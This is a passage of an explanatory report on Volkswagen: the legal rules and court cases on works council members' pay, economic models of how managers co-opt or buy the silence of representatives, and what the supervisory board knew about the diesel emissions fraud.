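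Defendants are presumed innocent until a final conviction. The 2023 ruling overturned the four managers' acquittals but did not convict them, and Osterloh was not a defendant in that trial.

### How to work out what a council member should earn

To apply the rules on council members' pay, an employer must know which employees are comparable and what counts as a normal career. The courts have defined both narrowly.

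Comparable employees are those who did similar work when the member took office and were equally qualified for it. According to the Federal Court of Justice, skills the member later acquires on the council count only if they relate to the old job. A career is normal if most of these colleagues typically had it. For example, if six of ten comparable electricians later became master craftsmen, the electrician on the council should be paid like a master craftsman, but not if only two did.

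Section 78 also entitles a works council member to the pay for a particular post if they would have been promoted to it had they not held office. Lawyers call this a hypothetical career, or fictitious promotion. The Federal Labor Court treats it as a separate claim because it depends on one person's prospects, while the other claim depends on what happened to a group.

The accused managers had tried to justify Osterloh's pay with a much looser version of this idea. They argued that the four men had exceptional careers and should be compared with managers. The men had passed the management test, negotiated with board members as equals, handled complex tasks and received offers of management jobs. The federal judges rejected the argument because it placed a value on the council work itself. They also refused to infer from that work that a member had the potential to rise to the top.

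Lawyers disagreed about how much room the ruling left employers. Boberg, in a law firm's summary of the ruling titled *Germany*, advised employers to consider only the comparison group, not how the member's own career might have developed. Freshfields thought that basing pay on a hypothetical career was arguably still lawful but hard to distinguish from a forbidden special career. Volkswagen took the cautious view.

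### The mechanic whose pay Volkswagen cut

After the 2023 ruling, Volkswagen reviewed the pay of its council members. One of those whose pay it cut was a trained car mechanic with a foreman's qualification. His monthly pay fell from just under 7,093 euros to 6,454, according to Heuking's *Burden of proof in the case of decreased works council remuneration* (2025), a law firm's report on his lawsuit. The details are in the judgment of the Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), *7 AZR 46/24* (2025).

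The mechanic had joined Volkswagen in 1984 and was operating plant machinery at pay grade 13 when he became a full-time council member in May 2002. The company's odd-numbered grades are for particular kinds of work, and employees move up to the next even-numbered grade within two years. From 2003 to 2015 he rose one grade at a time, to grade 20. Each time, Volkswagen told him it was adjusting his pay to that of comparable employees with a normal career.

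In 2023 Volkswagen redid the calculation. It could find no comparable machine operator who had been at grade 13 in 2002, so it started from colleagues at grade 12. It kept only those with a foreman's qualification, which left eleven, all within six years of the mechanic in age and length of service. Their median grade had reached 16, a rise of four grades. Volkswagen added four grades to the mechanic's original 13 and got 17. The two-year step then raised the result to 18.

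The result depends on judgment calls, such as the starting grade and how much weight to give the foreman's qualification. Volkswagen also refused to name the eleven colleagues, citing data protection, so the mechanic could not easily check whether they were comparable to him. Volkswagen paid him at grade 17 in February 2023 and at grade 18 from March. It also demanded 2,592.96 euros back for the previous four months. He paid, reserving the right to reclaim the money, and sued. The law firm Buse puts the cut at 500 euros a month, but the 639.50 euros he claimed for each month at grade 18 fits Heuking's figures.

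The mechanic also pointed out that a production manager had offered him a job as a production coordinator in October 2015. Two of the three coordinator posts were vacant, he had the right qualifications, and the manager considered him the ideal choice. He did not apply because he had become chair of a works council committee in July and did not want to give that up so soon. Volkswagen replied that the risk of prosecution prevented it from taking hypothetical careers into account.

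The regional labor court in Lower Saxony ordered Volkswagen to pay most of what he wanted. It thought he had to prove that the comparison group entitled him to grade 20 and had not done so, but it accepted the claim based on the coordinator job. On 20 March 2025 the Federal Labor Court set this judgment aside and sent the dispute over the money back to the regional court. It also dismissed his request for a general ruling that Volkswagen must treat him as a grade 20 employee, because it was too vague.

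Volkswagen won its appeal, but the court's rule favors council members. Normally a member who wants more pay has to prove that comparable colleagues earn it. But if the employer grants a raise that the member could take as an adjustment to colleagues' pay, and later withdraws it, the employer must prove that the raise was objectively wrong. The mechanic had relied mainly on Volkswagen's letters, with the coordinator job as a fallback argument. The lower court therefore has to decide first whether Volkswagen can prove its mistake, and needs to consider the lost promotion only if Volkswagen succeeds.

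The burden of proof matters because the evidence is often twenty years old and in the company's files. If the council member bore the burden, an employer could cut his pay and wait for him to reconstruct the careers of colleagues whose names he did not know. This rule makes such a cut riskier. On the same day, the Bundesarbeitsgericht also sent back another dispute over a full-time member's pay, in *7 AZR 181/24* (2025).

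Other cases have made it clearer that hypothetical careers count toward pay. In January 2025 the regional labor court held that a council member's hypothetical career could lead to a management job, and that the title "manager" alone did not rule this out, according to its annual report, the *Jahresgeschäftsbericht 2025* (Landesarbeitsgericht Niedersachsen, 2026). The losing side appealed. In November, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2025) decided that a council member from Emden, where Volkswagen has a plant, was entitled to a higher pay band from August 2022 because he would otherwise have been promoted. One issue was whether skills he had gained in office could count.

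The regional court has been stricter about perks. In November 2025 it held that a company car for private use was an illegal favor if the member got it only because of the council work. The Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) was still hearing disputes about council members' careers in 2026. Its *7 AZR 114/25* (2026) concerns a council member who had gone through her employer's internal appointment process for managers in 2017 and received a contract in a higher pay band. The employer had assumed that she would have reached that band without serving on the council.

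### What parliament changed in 2024

The wave of pay cuts prompted the government to amend the law. According to Freshfields, the government appointed a commission of experts in 2023 under Rainer Schlegel, the president of the Federal Social Court. Its members included Ingrid Schmidt, a former president of the Federal Labor Court, and the law professor Gregor Thüsing, one of the scholars the federal judges had listed as disagreeing with them. From the start, the government ruled out a separate salary for council work.

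In its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Behebung der Rechtsunsicherheiten bzgl. der Vergütung von Betriebsratsmitgliedern* (2024), Volkswagen urged lawmakers to approve the new rules soon to end the legal uncertainty over works council members' pay. The rules took effect on 25 July 2024.

Under the amended section 37, employers should normally choose the comparison group as of when the member took office, and may choose a new one later only for an objective reason. An employer and its works council can agree on a procedure for choosing the group. Courts may then overturn the agreed definition of who is comparable only if it is grossly wrong. The same applies to the choice of individual colleagues if both sides agree on it in writing.

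Under a new sentence in section 78, which deals with the hypothetical career, pay is neither a favor nor a disadvantage if the member personally meets the company's requirements for it and the employer has not misused its discretion in setting it. Section 37 remains separate, and the minimum pay under it does not include hypothetical promotions, according to the official explanation of the bill, which the Federal Labor Court cited in the mechanic's case.

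The amendment makes it easier for an honest employer to get pay right, but it also relies on agreement between the employer and the works council, which the favoritism ban is supposed to keep apart. In 2012, Volkswagen and its general works council replaced the 1991 rules with a new agreement under which a commission proposed pay to the company, and the large bonuses continued. Under the new law, a former assembly worker's comparison group still consists mostly of assembly workers, so an agreement could not easily use that group to justify a bonus like Osterloh's. A more generous reading of section 78 would be a likelier way to justify one.

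### What should a representative earn?

After the acquittals, Automobilwoche reported that IG Metall wants the law to allow more generous pay. Those who agree with the union argue that the chair of a large company's works council negotiates with top managers as an equal and does work much like theirs. A chair who earns an assembly worker's wage may also have trouble standing up to them, and capable employees may not run for office if it means giving up a career. The mechanic turned down a promotion because of his council work. If the law had ignored that offer, he would have gone without the higher wage until he retired.

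Low pay can also make representatives dependent on management. Since the employer makes the initial estimate, a member who fears a cut has a reason to avoid conflict with management. Volkswagen's 2023 review followed a criminal ruling and, as far as the court record shows, was not a punishment for opposing management. But a less scrupulous employer could use such a review to punish opposition.

The case against high pay is that it threatens council members' independence. The Federal Court of Justice applies a strict standard because members are supposed to represent their colleagues without hoping for money from the employer. The BDA, the national employers' federation, made a similar point in its guide to the amendment, *Handreichung zur Betriebsrätevergütung* (2024), which says that a works council is "no co-manager" and that council work creates no pay claims of its own. Employers have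 an interest in this position, since it keeps councils cheaper and out of business decisions, but the danger to independence is real. The mechanic's grade 20 salary in 2023 came to about 85,000 euros a year. Osterloh had earned almost nine times as much in his best years, and his rank and bonus came from the same system as those of the managers he was supposed to keep in check.

The argument about losing a career justifies paying representatives what they would probably have earned, but not paying a former assembly worker like a top manager because he has become powerful on the council. Anyone who thinks the job deserves a manager's salary would still have to defend the way Volkswagen paid the bonuses. They were voluntary, and managers approved a new amount every year. Osterloh's bonus fell to 374,000 euros in 2016, and the regional court never explained how the managers had arrived at any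 of the figures. More than half of his income in those years depended on managers whose contracts he helped approve as a member of the supervisory board.

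## When does it pay a representative to stay silent?

Neither of Volkswagen's pay affairs produced proof that a manager had bought a particular vote. But a representative can also help management by keeping quiet about what he knows. Sociologists have described how leaders win over the people who are supposed to check them, and economists have tried to work out when doing so is worth the price.

### How representatives drift toward the people they check

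Co-optation means giving potential opponents a role in an organization to win their support. The sociologist Philip Selznick brought the term into the study of organizations in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a book about the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams, control floods and supply electricity in a poor part of the South. Local interests could have obstructed the agency, so it ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, which were close to the main farmers' lobby. The agency gained powerful defenders, but they steered the program toward better-off farmers and away from some of its conservation aims.

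Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the agency gave up real power without announcing it. In formal co-optation, an organization gives outsiders a public role and a share of the responsibility, but little power. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter that builds on his work, Selznick's book inspired other scholars to study organizations as places where interest groups struggle for power. *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, puts more weight than Selznick did on open conflict and domination during the New Deal.

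Volkswagen's employee directors do not fit the formal type, because the law gives them their seats and managers cannot remove them. Hartz's dealings with Volkert look more like the informal type, including the harm to the organization. Hartz wanted goodwill and ended up meeting one demand after another.

Robert Michels, a sociologist who belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, thought that elected leaders drift away from their members even if nobody tries to win the leaders over. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), which reprints excerpts from his book *Political Parties*, begins with organizations that kept their delegates under close control. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected and could not start wage talks without an authorization signed by every member. Some early English unions picked delegates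 by rotation or by lot.

These methods stopped working when the job began to require legal knowledge and negotiating skill, so parties and unions trained specialists. Of the 141 students at the Social Democrats' school in Berlin in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found a post in it right after the course, and 40 had to return to manual work. Michels thought such schools unintentionally widened the gap between leaders and members. Members of a large organization see only summary reports, and their control over the officials becomes, in his words, "purely fictitious."

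The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* notes that Michels was dissatisfied with explanations based on leaders' motives and looked for the constraints that organization itself imposes. He summed up his conclusion as "Who says organization says oligarchy." Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) partly agrees, accepting that workers who become full-time officials usually stop being working class and that the party offers them social mobility and relative affluence. Michels called the tendency a law, though his examples cannot prove that it is one. But Volkert did full-time council work for 27 years, and after that long a representative may have more in common with the personnel director than with the people on the assembly line.

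Money is the most obvious way for managers to speed up this drift, and the easiest for a court to recognize. They can also offer status, such as a rank, a title or a parking space next to the board's. A career in management, or the prospect of one after leaving office, gives a representative a reason not to make enemies. Access is harder to object to, because a works council leader who can call the chief executive gets more done for the staff. But he may also begin to avoid quarrels that would end that access.

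Representatives also depend on management for information. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A supervisory board has the formal authority to dismiss an executive, but if its members know only what he tells them, he may control much of what they decide. He can give a cooperative member early and candid briefings and leave a difficult one with only the written reports. The duty of secrecy then keeps the favored member from passing on what was said.

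The favoritism ban covers money, rank and promotion, but it can do little about access and information, because a works council needs both to do its job.

### Tirole's supervisor

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of how people in a hierarchy can collude against whoever is at the top. The central point of the working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), is that such coalitions may considerably reduce supervisors' effort and communication within the organization.

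In the model, a principal owns the firm, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. Output depends on the agent's effort and on conditions that the agent knows and the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of those conditions. He cannot forge proof, but he can hide it and claim that he found nothing, and the agent can pay him to do so.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker makes parts that the owner values at 6 euros each. When the material is bad, the owner must pay him 18 euros to make ten parts. When it is good, the work takes less effort, and he would make ten parts for 8 euros or twelve for 18. If he passes off good material as bad, he makes ten parts, collects 18 euros and is 10 euros better off. If the supervisor proves that the material was good, the owner can demand twelve parts for the same 18 euros, and the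 worker loses that gain. So the worker will pay the supervisor up to 10 euros to say nothing.

The owner can outbid the worker by paying the supervisor 10 euros for each proof. He can also reduce the worker's gain from lying by asking for only eight parts when the material is bad. The worker then needs 8 euros' worth of effort with bad material and 2 with good, so a lie earns him 6 euros instead of 10. But the owner loses output when the material is bad. In Tirole's model the owner does best with a contract that leaves no bribe worth paying, even though such a contract costs him something.

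If the owner has to pay the supervisor the full 10 euros, he saves nothing by having a supervisor unless he can lower the supervisor's basic wage. Supervision is more valuable if a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the briber, because the owner can then outbid it with a smaller payment. Economists call this loss of value the transaction cost of collusion. Most models assume it, but Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive it in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* from the amount at stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and his aversion to risk.

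In Tirole's model, the agent pays the supervisor to hide what the supervisor has found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor beforehand not to look. They found that the principal can ignore this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Hartz's payments to Volkert resemble this second deal more than Tirole's because, as far as the courts established, he was not paying Volkert to suppress any particular discovery.

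In a German company, the executives are the agent and an employee director is one of the supervisors. The principal is harder to identify, because the employee director answers to the staff who elected him but also has a duty to the company as a whole. He earns nothing extra for finding something wrong, because his board fee is fixed and the favoritism ban forbids rewards for council work. The owner's first defense in the example, outbidding the bribe, is therefore not available.

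### What silence costs

The reasoning can be reduced to one inequality. This is a simplification of the collusion models, not a formula from Tirole's article. A bribe can work when

kG > R + pL

G is what managers gain if the representative stays silent, and so the most they would pay for his silence. k is the share of each euro they pay that reaches him as value. R is what he would earn by speaking up, in votes, reputation or money. p is the chance that someone exposes the deal, and L is what he would lose if that happened.

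Suppose, with invented figures, that a representative's silence is worth 10 million euros to the managers and that he receives half of whatever they spend to buy it. Speaking up would earn him 20,000 euros, while staying silent carries a 10 percent chance of exposure, which would cost him 1 million. Then kG is 5 million euros, and R + pL is 20,000 plus 100,000, or 120,000. The managers therefore have to spend just over 240,000 euros to outweigh what he would give up and risk by staying silent. That is less than 3 percent of what they gain.

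A value of 0.5 for k is plausible. After deductions, Volkert received 43% of the 1.95 million euros that Hartz paid in special bonuses.

The table shows how far each figure would have to change, with the others held constant, before the bribe stops working.

| Figure | In the example | Level that blocks the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| G, managers' gain from silence | 10 million euros | 240,000 euros or less |
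| k, share that reaches the representative | 0.5 | 0.012 or less |
| R, earnings from speaking up | 20,000 euros | 4.9 million euros or more |
| p, chance of exposure | 0.1 | None |
| L, loss if exposed | 1 million euros | 49.8 million euros or more |

Cutting G is the only single change that looks achievable and would block the bribe, for example by splitting up a decision so that no single secret is worth millions. Even if exposure were certain, a bribe of a little over 2 million euros would still cover the representative's loss. But several moderate changes can block the bribe together. If k falls to 0.25, p rises to 0.5 and L rises to 5 million euros, the managers would have to offer more than 10 million euros, which is more than the silence is worth to them.

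The inequality leaves out the manager's own risk. Suppose the chance of exposure is 90 percent, so the representative wants 1.84 million euros. A manager who would lose more than about 9.1 million if caught no longer gains enough to pay that. Better detection can therefore deter the manager even if the representative would still accept a bribe. This assumes that the manager pays out of his own gain. Hartz used Volkswagen's money, and a manager who does that can afford almost any price as long as he thinks nobody will notice.

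Buying silence also costs more when more people know the secret. A company that wants to buy a works council's decision needs only a majority, as Rieble pointed out, but to keep a secret it has to pay everyone who could reveal it. At 240,000 euros each, 41 people would cost 9.84 million, and a 42nd would make the deal unprofitable. In practice the deal would fail with far fewer people, since each additional person raises the chance of exposure.

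The two sides also can't enforce a secret deal in court, so the representative could take the money and still talk, or the manager could stop paying. Yearly payments reduce both risks, because each side has something to lose next year. The first payment also reduces how much the manager must pay later. A representative who has accepted it exposes himself if he speaks up, so R falls, perhaps far below zero.

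Some forms of co-optation cost a company much less than a bribe. An invitation to join a small circle of top managers may cost almost nothing and mean a great deal to the person invited, so k can exceed 1. Such an invitation is legal and visible, so there is little to expose, and p and L hardly matter. If k is 1 and L is zero, the managers in the example need only offer something the representative values at a little more than 20,000 euros.

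### When silence needs no payment

R can be negative without any earlier payment. If a representative reveals that a product is illegal or unsafe, sales may fall, and the people who elected him may lose jobs or bonuses. They may vote him out. Even if they don't, he may care enough about them to count their loss as his own.

Suppose that speaking up would cost him the equivalent of 30,000 euros in this way. Exposure would cost him, say, 100,000 euros in lost reputation and office, which is less than it would cost a bribed colleague because he has taken no money. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, R + pL is −30,000 + 10,000 = −20,000, so he is better off silent even if management offers him nothing. The managers may not know that he has found out.

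This is a case of shared interest, because the voters have the same reason to stay silent as their representative. In co-optation, management gives him a reason they do not have. A ban on favors does nothing here because there is no favor. But an employee director still has a duty to protect the company's assets, and a court could hold him liable for hiding a serious danger to them, which raises L. In the example, silence stops paying once the chance of exposure exceeds 30 percent, or once the cost of speaking up falls from 30,000 euros to less than 10,000.

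Staff elect a works council to protect their jobs, so a member who stays silent to protect those jobs has arguably represented them faithfully. The harm falls on customers, shareholders or the public, who have no vote in the council election. It may also fall on the staff later, because a secret can do far more damage if it comes out after ten years than after ten weeks. The representative's choice therefore depends partly on whether he thinks anyone will find out. Workers close to retirement and workers at the start of their careers may want different things from him.

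The two can also occur together. At Volkswagen, where staff bonuses depend on the company's profits, a representative could stay silent for his voters' sake while also receiving a manager's salary. An investigator would then have to show that he would have spoken up without the salary, which is very hard. Better evidence would come from comparing him with colleagues who knew the same facts and had the same voters but received no favors.

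### Managers and workers against the shareholders

Shared interest need not involve a secret. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, modeled a company in which managers and workers are natural allies and the shareholders pay for the alliance. It starts with how managers get employees to work hard. They can supervise closely, or they can supervise loosely and pay so well that nobody wants to risk being fired. In the model a worker makes an effort only if

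q × (w − w₀) ≥ c

where q is the chance that management catches someone who shirks, w the wage, w₀ what the worker could earn elsewhere and c the cost of the effort to him.

Suppose, with invented figures, that workers could earn 40,000 euros a year elsewhere and that effort is as unpleasant to them as losing 5,000 euros a year. If managers catch half of those who shirk, they have to pay 50,000 euros a year to deter shirking. If they catch only a quarter, they have to pay 60,000. In a company with 1,000 workers, the stricter supervision saves 10 million euros a year in wages.

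Strict supervision is unpleasant for managers, however, because it brings conflict, unpopularity and harder work. Pagano and Volpin call avoiding it the benefit of a quiet life. A manager who owns 1 percent of the shares would get only 100,000 euros of the 10 million euro gain from strict supervision. If he values a quiet life more than that, he pays the higher wages. An investor who bought half the company would gain 5 million euros and would probably choose strict supervision, so the workers prefer the manager they have.

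Managers can use employees to defend against a hostile takeover in two ways. They can sign long-term contracts at high wages, which a buyer cannot cut, making the company less attractive. They can also count on employees to resist, by refusing to sell any shares they hold or by protesting. When the steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch announced a hostile bid for its rival Thyssen in March 1997, Thyssen's management warned that thousands of jobs were at risk. Unions, politicians and the media joined the protest within two weeks. Krupp withdrew its bid and later negotiated a friendly deal.

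In Tirole's model, the agent and supervisor have to strike a secret bargain, and Tirole assumes that both will keep it. In Pagano and Volpin's model, managers and workers need no bargain. The manager still prefers high wages after the threat of a takeover has passed, so workers can trust him to keep paying them.

Some evidence supports the model. Pagano and Volpin cite a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan finding that annual wages rose by 1 to 2 percent more in companies whose home state had passed a law against takeovers than in a control group. The study *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* found that large employee voting rights protected managers and let them make acquisitions that lost value for shareholders. Employees supported managers only if the managers treated them well. It also found that, after such acquisitions, companies with a large block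 of employee shares were less likely to receive a takeover bid within three years. These findings concern shareholders' losses, and none shows that employees helped conceal anything.

Volkswagen differs from the company in the model because the Porsche and Piëch families control more than half of the shareholder votes. Such an owner would gain a great deal from lower wages and, in the model, would insist on them. The families cannot easily do so, because labor and the state can outvote them on the supervisory board. A Volkswagen manager who wants a quiet life therefore has a reason to keep the works council content, whether or not anyone is planning a takeover.

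### Conscience, loyalty, rivals and ignorance

These models assume that people weigh only gains and losses. Many real representatives would refuse 240,000 euros because taking it is wrong, whatever the values of k and p. Conscience may also explain why co-optation so often avoids cash, since someone who would refuse cash may accept a first-class flight as part of the job.

A representative may report a manager's misconduct out of loyalty to colleagues, or hide it out of loyalty to the company or to a manager who once saved jobs. Volkert and Hartz had avoided mass layoffs together before the first secret bonus, so each might have protected the other to some extent even without money.

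Rivals for office raise both R and p. A challenger in the next works council election gains votes by exposing a leader who has grown too close to management, and a leader who expects such a challenge has more reason to speak up. Rivals have this effect only if the challenger can find out what is happening and voters want to know. When disclosure would threaten jobs, the challenger has the same reason as the leader to keep quiet.

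A representative may also stay silent because he knows nothing. In Tirole's model the supervisor may find no proof, but the agent cannot decide how much the supervisor is able to find, as executives often can. Keeping a representative ignorant requires no bribe and leaves no witness, and from outside his silence looks the same as bought silence. Only records of who received which information, and when, can show the difference.

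## What did the supervisory board know about the diesel fraud, and what did it do?

No public record shows that Volkswagen's supervisory board knew of the defeat device before September 2015. Members say they knew nothing until then, and one complained that management had kept the news from them for two weeks. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the board until April 2015, reportedly claimed that he had warned its executive committee that spring. The people he named denied it. In 2017 a court ordered an audit to find out when the board learned of the device, but the order later lapsed.

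There is much more evidence about the staff who built and hid the software than about what the supervisory board knew. In April 2015, while managers were misleading American regulators about the software, the employee directors and Lower Saxony blocked Piëch's attempt to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. After the fraud came out, the board ordered an investigation and reached a settlement in which Winterkorn agreed to pay 11.2 million euros. The settlement was still in the courts in 2026.

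### How the defeat device worked

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. In 1998 the United States adopted much stricter NOx limits, which carmakers had to meet fully from the 2007 model year. Nobody may sell a new car there without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the EPA does not certify cars that have a defeat device. California's regulator issues its own certificate.

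Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognized this pattern and put the engine into a mode that met the emissions limits. On the road it used a different mode, in which the emissions controls worked much less well and the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of NOx. This description comes from the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to in January 2017 as part of its guilty plea with the US Department of Justice.

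Selling diesel cars in America was an important goal for Volkswagen. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-liter engine for that market, the EA 189. The managers in charge realized that they could not meet the new US emissions limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they had software written to cheat the emissions tests.

Audi's engineers did something similar with a larger 3.0-liter engine, which reduced NOx by injecting a mixture of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Injecting enough all the time would have meant a bigger tank, less trunk space and more frequent service stops, so the software injected less when no test was running. About 590,000 diesel cars with a defeat device were sold in the US, according to the US Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Volkswagen*.

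### What engineers and managers knew from 2006 to 2014

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi. On 17 May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning its only purpose was to cheat the test. The engineer added that they could not use it in that form for the American engine.

In the fall of 2006, other engineers objected, with their bosses' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. They explained the software to him at a meeting in November. He decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

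The team was still arguing a year later. On 5 October 2007 his successor chaired a heated meeting and approved the project, although he knew the cars could pass the tests only with the software. Six weeks later he emailed a colleague photos of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel". The first of the cars went on sale as 2009 models.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. In July they explained this to the new head of the brand's engine development and to a manager responsible for quality and product safety. Both men told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the software.

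The engineers then made the device more precise. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. One sign of a test was that the steering wheel didn't turn, since nobody steers a car on a dynamometer. In April 2013 this feature was approved by the manager the engineers had briefed in summer 2012, who by then ran engine development for the whole company. Volkswagen later installed it in customers' cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

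In March 2014 some employees learned of a study that the International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned from West Virginia University. In road tests, two of the three diesel cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted NOx. When regulators began to ask why, engineers formed a task force, and senior managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April the task force gave the quality manager a presentation that included the possible fines per car. For another year the company offered regulators technical fixes and explanations that left out the real cause.

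The six managers accused in the statement all worked below the management board. The highest-ranking ran development for the Volkswagen brand and had about 10,000 people under him. The statement describes the engineers taking their objections to their own superiors, and it does not mention the works council or the supervisory board in connection with those objections.

The statement does not clear either board. Prosecutors and the company wrote that it left out some of the facts they knew, and that the investigation of individuals was continuing. Both boards took part in approving it, according to a certificate from Volkswagen's lawyers, and the company promised never to contradict it in public. Volkswagen had an obvious interest in a text that put the blame as low in the company as the evidence allowed.

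Winterkorn's posts also put him close to the people who knew. From 2007 he was responsible for research and development, quality assurance and legal affairs on the management board, and until the end of June 2015 he also chaired the Volkswagen brand's board, according to the company's invitation to its June 2026 shareholders' meeting (Volkswagen, 2026). This makes it plausible that he heard something about the fraud, but does not prove it.

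### Why the board kept Winterkorn in April 2015

In mid-April 2015 Piëch told Der Spiegel that he was "at a distance" to Winterkorn. Piëch had made Winterkorn chief executive, and nobody knew why he had turned on him or why he did so in public. Volkswagen had earned more than 12 billion euros the year before and was about to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker, though its core brand had thin margins and was doing badly in the United States. This account comes from Hartwich (2015), *Germany's corporate governance problem*, a newspaper column.

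Piëch took the matter to the executive committee, where all five other members backed Winterkorn. They were the three employee representatives, Lower Saxony's minister president Stephan Weil, and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche. Piëch seemed to give up, then tried again, and had to resign as chair. His deputy Berthold Huber, a former head of IG Metall, took over as interim chair.

Hartwich thought Winterkorn had survived because unionists and politicians saw him as someone who would protect jobs. Hartwich was arguing against codetermination and quoted no unionists or politicians, but his explanation fits their interests. He didn't explain why Wolfgang Porsche, one of the most important owners, voted with labor. That vote is hard to reconcile with Hartwich's conclusion that Volkswagen's private owners are "effectively powerless".

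Piëch could not have won in the full board either. With the ten employee directors and the state's two members against him, he could have had at most eight of the twenty votes, too few to dismiss a chief executive.

Piëch had relied on the employees' side for years. In Gulf News' *A scandal rooted in a moribund corporate culture*, a Financial Times article from late 2015, a former director recalled that Piëch would agree a position with the works council before going to the shareholders. In 2005 he joined the council in making an IG Metall member head of personnel, against the wishes of the chief executive and most shareholder directors. But in 2015 the council's leaders backed the then chief executive over him.

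As a result, a trade unionist chaired the supervisory board when the scandal broke. In the summer of 2015, the chair to whom Winterkorn had to report important matters was therefore an employee representative.

### Did Piëch warn the executive committee?

According to later press reports, Piëch said he had told members of the executive committee in spring 2015 about the cheating in the United States. If he was telling the truth, the employee representatives on the committee knew about a possible fraud when they defended Winterkorn. The people he named denied that he had warned them.

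Both sides had reasons to lie. Piëch had lost the chair to an alliance of these same people and could damage them with his claim. They would have risked losing their offices, and perhaps being sued for damages, if they had admitted that they knew and did nothing. A warning would explain his sudden break with Winterkorn, which puzzled observers at the time. But Piëch could also have demanded a written report from the management board, which would have gone to all twenty supervisory board members. If members are right that the supervisory board never discussed the rigged engine, he did not, and his claim would then count against him too.

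Neither the criminal convictions of 2025 nor that year's ruling on the settlement confirms his account, and the question remains open. The fraud trial in Braunschweig dealt with four managers who ran or worked in development. The Federal Court of Justice based its ruling on what Volkswagen had to tell its shareholders before they voted on the settlement.

### What management told the board in the summer of 2015

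In a letter of March 2021, the supervisory board accused Winterkorn of failing, from 27 July 2015 on, to find out promptly why Volkswagen's cars in the US contained illegal software and to make sure that the US authorities got truthful answers. The accusation does not cover the nine years before that date. Winterkorn rejected it.

Shortly before the scandal broke, the company admitted to the American authorities that its test results were false. On 18 September the EPA published a notice of violation. On 22 September Volkswagen announced that about 11 million cars worldwide had engines with suspicious emissions figures. Winterkorn left the management board the next day.

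Current and former supervisory board members told the Financial Times that they had known nothing about the cheating and had never discussed the rigged engine. A former member said technical matters "were not for us". A serving director was furious that management had taken two weeks in September to tell the board, and insisted that the board had nothing to do with the scandal.

If the accusation against Winterkorn is right, he had reason to investigate on 27 July, and arguably to inform the chair, more than seven weeks before the EPA issued its notice. The delay would then have been longer than the director thought.

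In the same article, Christian Strenger, an expert on corporate governance, thought the supervisory board's system of control had been deficient. Hans Hirt of the investment firm Hermes found it odd to say that the scandal did not concern the board, since it appoints the executives. Neither claimed that members had known about the fraud, so their criticism is compatible with the members' account.

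| Level of the company | Earliest date of knowledge or duty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in the Volkswagen brand's engine development | May 2006 | Email quoted in the agreed US statement |
| Head of that department | November 2006 | Agreed US statement |
| Head of development for the whole brand | July 2012, a year before he took that post | Agreed US statement |
| Winterkorn | Duty to investigate from 27 July 2015 | Volkswagen's claim for damages, which he rejected |
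| Supervisory board | September 2015, or spring 2015 for some members | Members' statements for the first date; Piëch's disputed claim for the second |

The first three rows are based on facts Volkswagen admitted in its guilty plea. The only evidence about the two boards is statements by people with a lot to lose.

### How the board investigated

The supervisory board formed a special committee on the diesel affair. In October 2015 it also commissioned a law firm to investigate causes and responsibilities, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil II ZR 154/23* (2025), the Federal Court of Justice's ruling on the settlement. The same month, Hans Dieter Pötsch became chair of the board. He had been Volkswagen's finance director until then and had served on the management board throughout the period under investigation.

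Before shareholders voted on the settlement in 2021, Volkswagen published the terms and a report by its two boards, but not the underlying legal opinions and findings. The higher regional court in Celle held that the company did not have to publish them, because they only explained how it had arrived at the settlement amounts.

Volkswagen did publish its conclusions about individuals, finding that Winterkorn, the former Audi chief Rupert Stadler, two other former members of Audi's management board and a former member of Porsche's had breached their duties. None of the five had served on Volkswagen's supervisory board. These conclusions may well be correct, but the supervisory board had commissioned the investigation, and some of its members would have been in trouble if the lawyers had found that they knew about the fraud.

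An independent audit could have removed this doubt. In 2017 the Celle court appointed a special auditor to examine the responsibility of both boards, particularly when they knew or should have known of the manipulation. He never started, because of his age, and the court appointed a replacement in 2020. After decisions by the Federal Constitutional Court in September 2022, the order was no longer in force. The Celle judges wrote in 2023 that it was uncertain whether anyone would order another audit.

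Volkswagen pleaded guilty and accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor for at least three years, according to the US Department of Justice. It also admitted that employees had destroyed documents. The monitor's job was to oversee the company's future conduct, not to find out what the supervisory board had known.

### The criminal trials

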